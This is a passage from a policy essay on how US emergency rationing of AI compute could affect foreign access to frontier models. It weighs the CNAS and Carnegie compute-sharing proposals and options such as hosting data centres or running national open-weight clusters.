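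Reports to the legislature would probably do little on their own. An annual report would come too late to correct a compute order that lasted a month. Weekly totals would be more useful, especially if they triggered an expiry date or a hearing.

### Access for other countries

Rationing by the US government would affect much of the world, because almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The European Union had less than 5%.

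Foreign customers are a convenient group to cut because they don't vote in American elections. Suppose they use 20% of the provider's civilian hours, or 456,000 a day. They would lose about 5% of their hours if officials spread the loss of 120,000 hours evenly across all customers, but 26% if officials protected every American customer.

Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarce and selective even without an emergency, for reasons that reinforce each other. Developers and governments worry about misuse, theft and copying. Serving more customers takes more chips, so a country can't use the size of its market to bargain for access as it could with ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Leicht also thinks that once the US government controls access for security reasons, it will use that control in trade disputes and other negotiations.

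Leicht predicts that American security agencies would get a new model first, followed by trusted defenders, most of them American companies, and then customers who had passed strict checks. Everyone else might get only a chatbot or another limited product until the next model was on its way. American companies might also become the "buyers of first resort" for American AI services. Leicht considers this a bad outcome for both economic growth and relations between countries.

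Falling AI prices do little to protect a country if its attackers have the newest model. In response to the common argument that AI gets cheaper, Leicht accepts that today's abilities may be very cheap next year, but says next year's best model will probably cost more to run than today's.

Events since Leicht wrote support his forecast of who would get the strongest models first better than his forecast that others would be shut out for a long time. American agencies and selected partners did get them first, but Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the general public in July, OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra to paying customers within days of its first partners, and by December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind. Leicht's forecast is most convincing for hacking abilities, where developers still reserve the least restricted versions for small groups.

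American think tanks have proposed ways of sharing compute that would also keep the United States in the lead. In the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) proposes keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, while giving other partners enough compute for less demanding work. She suggests joint sites with Britain and Australia, citing the precedent of Pine Gap, a top-secret base in the Australian desert that Americans and Australians run together. Gulf states, India and Brazil would get separate agreements with security conditions. Washington could also offer computing credits to universities, governments and charities in partner countries.

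Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose coalition of democracies to build data centres across its members' territory and give members preferential access to chips. The Biden administration tried tiered access in January 2025 with a rule that capped exports of computing power to most countries, but the Trump administration later withdrew it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest in their Carnegie paper that a version negotiated with allies would last longer than one Washington imposed.

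The CNAS plan would give most partners a useful service but leave them dependent on American decisions about the newest models. The Carnegie plan would give members more bargaining power, because they would own land, electricity supplies and perhaps data centres that American companies need. In an American data centre, a rated order goes ahead of an ordinary foreign contract, so either plan would help in an emergency only if the agreement specified what happens to the partner's share when the US government starts rationing.

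### What could a country without large data centres do?

Hosting an American company's data centre in return for guaranteed access is the most ambitious option. Leicht suggests that the host offer cheap or dedicated electricity and cut it off if the company breaks its promise. The company would then be left with an expensive data centre it could not run, so it would have good reason to lobby Washington against restrictions.

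However, cheap electricity may be the wrong thing to offer, because fast permits and a quick grid connection are worth more. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a data centre more than even a doubling of American electricity prices, and the paper calls electricity subsidies "likely to be money wasted". The typical project takes about 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, so many countries would have to speed up before they had much to bargain with.

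A 100-megawatt site could hold around 50,000 of Nvidia's recent GB200 chips. If the host country were guaranteed a tenth of them, it would have 5,000 chips, enough to run about 43,000 long agent tasks a day, which is probably plenty for a small country's cyber defence.

A government that hosts a data centre can tax and inspect the building, but it doesn't automatically control the models, which soon fall behind without updates from the developer. The United States could still use export controls to withdraw the newest model overnight. The building may also become a target, as in March 2026, when Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

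A country that can't attract such a project could rent reserved capacity in two or three others, so that it wouldn't lose all its capacity if one host government had an emergency. Neighbouring countries could share the cost, as European countries already do with supercomputers.

The cheapest precaution is a small national cluster with open-weight models already installed and tested. No foreign government could switch it off. At $11 an accelerator-hour, 100 accelerators would cost about $9.6 million a year and could do 864 long tasks a day. Late-2026 estimates put the models' hacking and defensive abilities about half a year behind those of the best closed models. That lag would be a disadvantage against a capable state, but it would matter less against most criminals, who use known weaknesses.
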